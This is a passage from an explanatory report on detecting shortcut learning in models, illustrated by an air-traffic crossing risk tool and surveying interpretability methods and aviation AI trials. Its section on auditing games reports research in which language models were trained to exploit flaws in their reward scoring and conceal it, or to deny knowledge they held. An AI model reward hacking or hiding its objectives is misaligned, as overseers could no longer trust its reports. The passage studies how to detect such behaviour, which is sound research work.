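Delzer and Bender tested a related method, SpRAy, which clusters cases according to which parts of an image influenced the answer. It worked well for the squares, but they couldn't get usable groups for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond hair task. In the smiling faces, only 6 of the 30 unsmiling pictures that the method put in the group with bold watermarks belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot. They already knew what they were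 looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

Sometimes the method found a different pattern from the one Delzer and Bender had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across part of the picture, which happened to occur only in healthy samples. In the blond hair task, it grouped pictures by background colour. Both patterns might be real shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this against.

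One known attribute can also produce several shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, audited networks trained on data in which an attribute, such as a patient's sex, was strongly correlated with the label. They trained a second network on balanced data and a third to recognise the attribute. They compared heatmaps from all three to estimate which regions of each image the audited network used because of the attribute, then sorted the images into eight recurring patterns.

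In the chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns centred on the shadow of the breast or on lower areas outside the lungs. A single map averaged over all the images could blur them together. The researchers also used the patterns to find errors. They learned from half of the test images which patterns were associated with mistakes, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth of those ranked images contained well over a fifth of the mistakes.

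To check that the regions mattered, Achara and colleagues covered parts of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. In one network, covering the eighth of the picture most relevant to the task lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points. Covering an eighth linked to the shortcut raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but the gap between the best and worst groups didn't shrink. The researchers warn that covering part of a picture can itself make it unlike the training data, so the test isn't conclusive. The audit also requires someone to name the attribute in advance, though the researchers suggest that slice discovery could be used to find candidates. Nor is the audit purely a test of behaviour, since the heatmaps come from inside the networks.

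A search through many slices will also turn up some that look bad only by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on every case, and a program examines 1,000 separate slices of 100 cases each. It will typically find one or two slices with at least 13 errors, more than twice the usual rate, even though the model is no less reliable on them. Engineers can guard against this by testing the model on new cases from a suspicious slice, much as Achara and colleagues tested their risk ranking on the other half of the images.

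Slice discovery wouldn't find the fault at the crossing. It finds places where the model's answers differ from the labels, and the tool's score of 0.1% matches the recorded rate of losses there. A search of the archive for the tool's worst errors would find other places, where 90 of the 91 recorded losses happened.

### Estimating what controllers prevented

To find the true risk at the crossing, engineers have to estimate what would have happened to the pairs of aircraft that controllers separated. They can simulate those pairs or draw conclusions from the pairs that controllers left alone. Either way, the archive has to include the controllers' instructions.

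A simulation starts just before the controller's instruction and lets both aircraft continue as they were. Suppose a controller turned B in the earlier example where B is 48.5 miles short of the crossing point. The archive shows no loss of separation, and neither does a single projection, in which the aircraft pass 6.0 miles apart. But they would have come within 5 miles if B had flown about 16 knots faster than expected. If errors in the expected speed follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 knots, about 6% of simulated runs end in a loss of separation. With a standard deviation of 15 knots, about 15% do.

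The pair's label then becomes a probability instead of a plain "no", and that probability depends heavily on the assumed errors. Engineers can check the assumptions against flights that received no instructions. They should avoid a simulator that learned flight paths from ordinary tracks, because its predictions may already include the turns that controllers usually order.

The second approach is *reweighting*. Each pair that controllers left alone stands in for similar pairs that they separated. If $a_i$ is the chance that a controller would separate a pair like pair $i$, then that pair counts $1/(1-a_i)$ times. The estimated risk without controllers is

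$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{left alone}}\frac{y_i}{1-a_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of all pairs, including those that controllers separated, and $y_i$ is 1 if pair $i$ lost separation and 0 if it didn't.

Away from the crossing, controllers separated half of the pairs, so each of the 4,500 pairs they left alone counts twice. The 90 losses recorded among those pairs therefore count as 180 among 9,000. That gives the correct risk of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 2.4%.

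At the crossing, each of the five pairs that controllers left alone counts 200 times, so the one loss of separation among them becomes 200 among 1,000 pairs. This gives the same 20% as counting the five pairs directly, with the same interval of about 0.5% to 72%. If each of the five pairs had a 20% risk, there was a 33% chance that none would lose separation, which would have made the estimate zero. To narrow the interval to about 5 percentage points either way, the engineer would need some 250 pairs that controllers left alone. Controllers leave alone 5 of the 1,000 pairs each month, so collecting that many would take about four years.

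Reweighting also assumes that the pairs left alone were comparable to the others. This is true in the example, but real controllers leave alone the pairs that look safe. If the pairs they left alone at the crossing had a true risk of 2%, reweighting would give an estimate near 2%, and four more years of data would make the engineer more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

She can reduce this bias by comparing similar cases, for instance by estimating $a_i$ separately for pairs with similar projected distances. This works only if the archive includes everything that affected both the controller's decision and the risk. A pilot's radio report of turbulence might affect both but be missing from the archive.

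Controllers would almost never leave two jets at the same level on course to pass 2.8 miles apart. For such pairs, $1-a_i$ is close to zero and the archive contains no examples to reweight, so an engineer who wants to know their risk has to simulate them.

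## Finding shortcuts by looking inside the model

Anyone running a behavioural test must choose which inputs to change or which cases to group. An engineer who has the crossing tool's weights can instead trace the calculation from two flight paths to a score of 0.1%. The intermediate numbers are unlabelled, so she needs a method that turns them into something a person can judge.

### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

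A *heatmap* shows how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a weighted sum, such as the calculation with two cues, these contributions are the terms of the sum, so they show which cue determined the output.

A deep network passes its input through many layers of units, so the contributions are harder to trace. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit divides its share of the output among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

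$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the share already assigned to unit $j$. If a unit with a share of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. When the process reaches the pixels, their shares add up to the original output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as horses. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. People had used the dataset for years without noticing the tags. If one source supplied many of the horse pictures, that source was a confounder, because it affected both the tag and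 the subject.

The researchers then tested what the heatmaps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but hardly changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These are behavioural tests, but without the heatmaps the researchers would have had little reason to try them. They call relying on a cue like the tag *Clever Hans* behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

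Looking at thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender later struggled to use. It computes a heatmap for each picture, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, groups similar ones and looks for groups that are clearly distinct from the rest. A person then inspects a few groups instead of every picture. For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps: horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

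SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square pictures, so software fills in the borders of other pictures to make them square. In aeroplane pictures, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

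### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The person who saw the tag in the heatmaps could tell at once that it was irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

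Heatmaps could reveal the tag to someone who already suspected it and looked at images that contained it, but they also gave false alarms. In one test, models estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical images. Heatmaps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the type of heatmap. Those from sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. No type of heatmap reliably exposed the blurred background, which the researchers class as a non-visible signal.

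Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its answers. Others also saw heatmaps, scores for how much the answers depended on named concepts, or the training examples that had most influenced an answer. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

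| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the shortcut model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it after one. Heatmaps and concept scores had some use, since people who saw them rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using the shortcut model. The warning also lowered the sound model's rating in two of the four groups, so part of its effect was general distrust.

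*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the opposite view, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale. The two positions are closer than they sound, because explanations can contain a detectable trace of a shortcut even if a person looking at them doesn't recognise it. An engineer with a single suspect model has to recognise that trace.

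### Concepts in a network's activations

Heatmaps highlight places in the input. Other methods search *activations*, the numbers a network computes between input and output, for patterns that stand for something a person can name.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, combine such a search with a way to pick out the suspicious patterns. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which birds appear on land or water backgrounds. In training, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. The method takes a finished network and a set of correctly labelled pictures, without labels for the background:

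1. Collect the pictures that the network classifies as waterbirds, cut them into patches and record the activations for each patch.
2. Find ten patterns, the *concepts*, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate all those activations. The amounts can't be negative, so a concept can only be present or absent.
3. Collect the network's mistakes, both the waterbirds it missed and the landbirds it called waterbirds.
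4. For each mistake, change the activations slightly in the direction that would correct the answer, leaving the weights alone. If $a$ is the list of activations and $L$ the loss, the new list is $a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$, where $d$ sets the size of the step.
5. Check which concepts this step adds or removes.

A network that relies on water should miss waterbirds mainly when the water is absent, so correcting the answer should add the water concept. It should call landbirds waterbirds mainly when water is present, so correcting the answer should remove it. The score of a concept is the average of two rates:

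$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{missed}}+E_{\text{false}})$$

$E_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed waterbirds in which the step adds the concept, minus the share in which it removes it. $E_{\text{false}}$ is the share of false waterbirds in which the step removes the concept, minus the share in which it adds it. If $E_{\text{missed}}$ is 0.8 and $E_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, the score is 0.7. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a likely shortcut.

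They then removed the high-scoring concepts from the activations while the network was running. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender.

| Dataset and treatment | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original network | 82.1% | 45.9% |
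| Waterbirds, suspicious concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, original network | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, suspicious concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The method found part of the problem, though both networks still failed on many pictures in their worst group. Removing the concepts gave mixed results on a third dataset, of coloured digits. In CelebA, the suspicious concepts correlated only weakly with gender. The patches that activated them most showed the shape and length of the hair, so the network may have used long hair as a sign of blond hair. Someone who compared only the results for men and women might have missed this possibility.

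The score is based on the assumption that mistakes come mostly from the shortcut. But a network can also miss a waterbird because reeds hide half of it, and then the correction should add the bird. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs many mistakes. Like slice discovery, it would therefore have almost nothing to examine at the crossing, where the tool's low scores agree with the archive.

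### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands:

$$\hat a=b+\sum_k f_k d_k,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the pattern for feature $k$, $f_k \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features at once. People then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

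Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The classifier used a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced test it identified the profession only 62% of the time, because it relied mostly on gender. The researchers traced its answers to 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as those that responded to "she". Switching those 55 off raised accuracy to 88%. Further training on the same skewed data raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

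The repair required no biographies of male nurses, which is impressive because the training data contained no evidence against using gender as a cue. A person supplied that evidence, knowing that being a nurse doesn't depend on gender.

The same repair would fail at the crossing. If the engineer found every feature that represents location, switched them all off and retrained the tool on the archive, the tool would give every pair the average recorded rate, 0.91%, because nothing else in its inputs helps to predict the recorded outcome. That is still far below the true risk at the crossing. The biographies had correct labels, so removing the bad cue left a good one to learn from, but the labels in the archive are themselves the result of controllers' work.

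Later tests of sparse autoencoders were less encouraging. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team used sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful requests to a language model, and compared them with a *probe*, a simple classifier fitted directly to the activations. The probe did better, particularly on kinds of text it hadn't been fitted to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods across more than 100 datasets. The features seemed promising to them for spotting spurious correlations, but they could get similar results without using sparse autoencoders.

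Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied with a paper titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If an engineer already has labelled examples of a concept, the obvious choice is to fit a probe to them. But a sparse autoencoder's list of features might reveal a concept she hasn't thought of, which a probe can't do. This answers the first kind of negative result well, but only partly answers Kantamneni and colleagues, who also tried using sparse autoencoders to discover flaws in data. A list of features may still save an engineer time, but there is little evidence that it reveals shortcuts that no simpler method could find.

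### Auditing games

To measure how well people can find unknown faults in a network, researchers can plant one and ask others to look for it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of Olah's thinking when he led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of networks, describes an early version of this *auditing game*. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher has to work out what changed without looking at the network's mistakes. This rule matters because when ordinary tests miss a shortcut, the investigator has no mistakes to look at.

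Anthropic ran a larger test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. Because there were only four teams, and those given the weights were also given the data, the result can't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

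Later games gave a clearer comparison between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Sparse autoencoders could recover the word, as could the *logit lens*, which converts activations partway through the network into the words they would produce. Methods that used only the model's outputs were also effective. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same group trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The best techniques in every setting didn't look inside the model. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, and it often revealed the secret.

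*MechELK* (2026) describes a method for finding hidden knowledge, which a language model has but doesn't express. The method locates activations that seem to hold knowledge, alters them to check that they affect the answer, and then strengthens them to bring the knowledge out. The paper reports that this identifies hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer is wrong or evasive. That figure depends on how the researchers established what the model knew, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model knows the right one.

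All these games have a definite solution because someone planted the fault. At the crossing, an investigator could correctly report that the tool relies on location and still not know whether that reliance is a fault.

### Models that are wrong on cue

A model's activations might contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 96 models trained to make systematic mistakes on cue. The models answer correctly when the name Alice appears with a question, but follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. On addition problems with Bob's name, for example, they accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 120 + 45 = 265.

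The researchers fitted probes to activations from easy questions with Alice's name, then tested them on hard questions with Bob's. The best probing method ranked true statements above false ones with an average AUC of 0.79. Probes fitted to Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes fitted to right answers on Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two averages. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the fitting questions.

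Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while some on later layers switched to tracking Bob's answers. The probes were trained on Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's output are the same, so training could not separate the two. This is a small-scale version of the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, and here the probes often learned the direct translator.

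*Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the outside probe with a second persona, which researchers train inside the model to report information the model contains. These reports are model outputs, so people still need cases with known answers to check them, as they do with a model's written reasoning.

Mallen and colleagues took models that could already answer many of the questions and trained them to give wrong answers in some contexts. A probe on the crossing tool, like an honest reporter, could find only what the tool represents. The tool might represent the projected distance between two aircraft, which can be calculated from its inputs, but not the risk if no controller intervened, because nothing in its training depended on that risk.

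### Did the answer arise for the usual reason?

Another approach is to detect when a model is working in an unusual way, without decoding what it knows. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the idea using the vault and the diamond. Engineers start with cases in which they trust that the diamond is really there, and look for an explanation of how the model's internal workings lead it to predict a diamond on camera. They then check whether that explanation still holds for a new plan. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason.

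Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, *mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for unusual processing, which could occur even when the input looks normal. ARC acknowledges that nobody has yet defined "explanation" precisely enough to carry out the full plan.

Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler version on their models. They combined the outputs of probes on every layer into a list $x$, and recorded the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of these lists for Alice's easy questions. A new question counts as unusual if its distance from the mean is large:

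$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. Even an AUC that high could mean many false alarms. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, the detector can catch 88% of unusual cases while flagging 12% of normal ones. If one answer in 1,000 is unusual, fewer than one in 100 flagged answers will actually be unusual.

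The detector may also have had an easier task than the researchers intended. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that every trusted question contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by using a shortcut, checking whether the name was missing. They repeated the test with 16 names in each role, using names in the final test that the detectors had not learned from. Detection got worse or stayed the same on all but one of the datasets they compared.

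The same distance, applied to activations, gave an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, two small language models. Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.93 for addition but 0.53, close to chance, for judging whether a review was positive, although the model had learned Bob's rule for both. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than activations and made nearly the same distinctions. However, the autoencoders were trained on the model before it acquired its quirks, so they may have lacked features for them.

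There may also be a limit that no better detector can remove. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. The test takes a number $n$ and a smaller number $a$, and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), for every choice of $a$. Primes and numbers like 561 pass for different reasons, and the calculation doesn't show which reason applies. Mathematicians have found better tests, but there is no obvious way to derive them from this one. The author guesses there is about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is true and strong enough for the vault.

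The crossing tool presents a simpler obstacle. It usually gives a score of 0.1% because the pair is at the crossing. If engineers use the archive as their trusted set, the dangerous pair on the controller's screen gets its low score in the same way as most low-scoring pairs in that set, so the detector doesn't flag it. For the detector to treat the shortcut as unusual, engineers would need a trusted set in which scores are low for good reasons, so they would already have to know which low scores are justified.

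### What a model uses and what is valid

Even people who can read a whole model may not be able to tell from it whether a pattern is valid. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was written in plain words, but the doctors had to supply the reason not to act on it. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject.

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. Its heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers because the network had found that it could score endlessly by nudging the table. This strategy works in the video game, but a real table would soon register a tilt and end the ball. The heatmaps would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the strategy is a good one.

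Suppose the engineer inspects the crossing tool and correctly establishes that location alone lowers the score. She would find the same in both of the airspaces imagined earlier, whose archives are identical although only one of the crossings is dangerous. If she trains a tool on each archive, with the same starting weights and the examples in the same order, the two tools will have the same weights, so every heatmap, concept and feature will match. At the harmless crossing, the filed routes might turn away from each other just before they meet, and autopilots might fly the turns without a controller's instruction. The low score there would reflect a real safety pattern. A controller could leave the aircraft alone as long as the routes stayed the same, but doing so at the dangerous crossing would cause losses of separation.

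Olah has suggested using networks as microscopes, so that people learn about the world by studying the networks instead of letting them act on it. By studying the crossing tool, the engineer would learn that losses of separation at the crossing are rare in the archive, which is correct. She could then check the filed routes and recorded instructions, and ask the controllers who work the sector, to find out what keeps the aircraft apart there.

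## Checks before use in air traffic control

An engineer can informally ask controllers what keeps aircraft apart at a crossing, and an approval process could require this kind of check for every learned tool. The check matters more for a tool that scores risk than for one that forecasts congestion, because a bad risk score can lead to a loss of separation between two aircraft, while a bad forecast wastes time.

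### Advice and control in late 2026

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The main tool to enter service since then also leaves keeping aircraft apart to people.

The FAA launched its traffic management tool SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November announced its expansion to all 22 US en-route centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the software predicts congestion from about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing. FAA specialists send scheduling recommendations through a national command centre to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that makes SMART says it isn't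 meant to automate air traffic control.

The FAA's description of SMART is easy to misread. Graham (2026), in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*, quotes the agency as saying the tool will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes these as routing conflicts that cause delays, rather than pairs of aircraft about to lose separation.

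SMART could still have a similar fault if it learned about congestion from past traffic. A sector may look quiet in the records because traffic managers regularly sent flights around it. A tool that learned that the sector was quiet would recommend routes through it, which would likely cause delays and extra work for the sector's controllers.

The public evidence about testing is thin. The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each, but any such figure relies on an estimate of how long the flights would otherwise have taken. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for nationwide use. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch, and AVweb notes that the announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. According to Davis, officials told reporters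 that SMART had gone through phased testing and assessments.

In the UK, NATS has tested a system called Aimee at Heathrow. It uses cameras to monitor aircraft on and near the ground and alerts tower controllers to possible conflicts, as Scientific American reported in 2025. NATS is also a partner in Operation Blue Skies, a trial over the north-eastern Atlantic that uses Google's AI forecasts of where aircraft will leave contrails, ice clouds that trap heat. The Los Angeles Times article *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026) reports that controllers will move some flights up or down by as much as 2,000 feet to avoid those regions.

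When a controller moves a flight out of a forecast contrail region, nobody sees whether it would have left a contrail there. But the trial uses only 20 to 40 days each winter, so researchers can check the forecasts against traffic on other days. They can safely leave those flights alone, which they couldn't do with aircraft on course to lose separation.

In Europe, the closest thing to automated decisions is ARGOS, a prototype from EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates air traffic across the continent. Carvell and colleagues say that ARGOS is not yet in operation and that it is a set of hand-designed methods rather than a modern learned system. In Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, AI agents issue instructions to aircraft, but only in a simulator.

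### Project Bluebird's simulator and exam

Bluebird's simulator is a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of a real system that can be updated with data from that system. It covers the en-route airspace around London and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including controllers' instructions. Engineers choose a sector for an agent to control. The twin replays recorded traffic outside that sector and simulates each aircraft from the moment the agent takes charge of it.

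Real aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently, so the twin varies them at random. For a descending aircraft, it represents drag at height $h$ as

$$D(h)=\mu_D(h)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

where $\mu_D$ is the average drag for the aircraft type and the $\phi_i$ are fixed curves that describe the usual ways in which flights differ from it. For each simulated flight, the twin draws the weights $\alpha_i$ from a distribution fitted to past flights. It treats airspeed in the same way, then feeds both into standard equations of flight, which keep the result physically plausible. For Boeing 737-800s, Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real descents took. The two distributions differed by about 32 seconds on average.

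The agent sees only a wind forecast, while the twin simulates the aircraft flying through a "true" wind hidden from the agent. Simulated pilots can also respond late. The agent therefore can't succeed by memorising exact flight paths.

The agents also take the exam adapted from the NATS training course, which is set in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors grade each skill on a four-point scale over three thirty-minute runs, and a certified assessor then decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each one. An agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

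To check the grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score the same 19 runs, some performed by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, well above chance but far from perfect. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

Exam results have been published for two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet safety constraints. The table shows the skills on which the assessor passed each agent.

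| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon failed on safety without any loss of separation. The assessor wrote that Hawk also kept the aircraft apart throughout, but listed an unsafe instruction and six cases in which it hadn't ensured separation. Both agents would have passed a test that only counted losses. Such a count would also have been weak evidence, because 90 minutes without a loss can't rule out a true rate of nearly two an hour with 95% confidence. The instructors could fail the agents because they judged whether the aircraft would have stayed apart if pilots had responded slowly or the wind had changed.

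Neither agent learned its decisions from an archive, so neither could have picked up the crossing shortcut. Bluebird has also trained an agent by trial and error in the twin. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a possible future trial, states that this agent has completed the exam. Pepper and colleagues report exam rounds only for the rules-based and optimisation agents, so the exam result may be part of the case study's imagined scenario.

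An agent that learns in the digital twin can also learn the twin's mistakes, and a test in the same twin would miss them. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge part of this problem in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, where they ask whether engineers can assure the twin and an agent separately, since the two may interact in ways that nobody could predict from either alone.

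Bluebird also plans what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. In a *shadow trial*, a system receives live data and produces outputs, but nobody acts on them. As of January 2026, the project had access to a live data stream and was still developing the twin's ability to handle it. The project doesn't appear to have published results from such a trial.

### Which checks would expose the crossing error

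Suppose the crossing tool went through similar checks, in which a simple agent separates the pairs of aircraft the tool rates as risky and leaves the others alone.

| Check | What happens to a dangerous pair that the tool rates as safe | Would the outcomes expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old traffic | The controller in the recording separates it | No |
| Exam in the fictional sector | It never occurs, because the crossing isn't there | No |
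| Simulation of the real sector | Nobody separates it | Yes, if the simulation is sound |
| Live shadow trial | The controller on duty separates it | No |
| Supervised use as advice | The controller separates it unless the score persuades her not to | Only once losses occur |

In the simulated sector, the error would show up quickly. One in five pairs at the crossing loses separation without help, so if the agent left 20 pairs alone, the chance of seeing no losses would be about 1%. If the true risk were a thousand times smaller, engineers would need about 15,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. At 1,000 pairs a month, that is 15 months of traffic, which the twin could simulate in about nine days because it can run one sector about 50 times faster than real time.

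The simulation has to leave out what past controllers did inside the sector. Bluebird's twin can do this better than a model fitted to tracks alone, because it records instructions separately and can simulate a flight without them. Some traces of past control may remain, for instance if controllers often told descending aircraft to hurry. Controllers upstream also arrange the order in which aircraft enter the sector, and that order is realistic as long as they keep working in the same way.

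Keane and colleagues describe a *technical safety* metric that can identify risk before a loss of separation occurs. It projects aircraft forward with wide margins for uncertainty and tests whether they are certain to stay apart with no further instruction. The two jets due to pass 2.8 miles apart would fail this test, whatever score the tool gave them. The pair due to pass 6.0 miles apart would also fail if the margins allowed for a 20-knot tailwind.

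A shadow trial would make the crossing tool look excellent, because about one of 1,000 pairs in a month would lose separation, as the tool predicts. The trial would also record 995 pairs that the tool rated as safe but controllers chose to separate. An engineer who compared the scores with the instructions would notice this disagreement, but she might attribute it to over-cautious controllers unless she copied each situation into the twin and ran it without the instruction.

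Shadow trials are better at finding other faults, such as live data that arrive late, contain gaps or differ in format from the archive. Keane and colleagues plan to compare live data with historical records and raise a warning when the data are stale.

The case study describes a possible later stage in which the agent recommends instructions and a controller accepts, changes or overrides them. It warns that effective automation can gradually turn controllers into passive monitors. If that happened at the crossing, the error would become both more visible and more dangerous, because losses of separation would appear only as controllers stopped preventing them.

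### What EASA and the FAA ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published draft guidance on machine learning. It divides systems into those that assist people (level 1), those that work in a team with people (level 2) and more advanced automation (level 3), but covers only the first two levels. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between levels 2 and 3, and use the guidance to plan the evidence for their twin.

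EASA wants developers to show that their data are complete, relevant and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. Developers should keep separate data for training, validation and testing, and account for errors in sensors, data cleaning and labelling. Keane and colleagues describe a labelling error in which the NATS system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would start down too early. They correct this by using radar to measure how long pilots waited before descending.

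Developers have to define the operating limits, such as the airspace and types of flight the system is meant for. The system should warn people when conditions fall outside those limits. Users need explanations that are valid, suited to their expertise and brief enough for the time available. They also need to know how uncertain each output is. Developers should keep logs that let investigators trace what happened.

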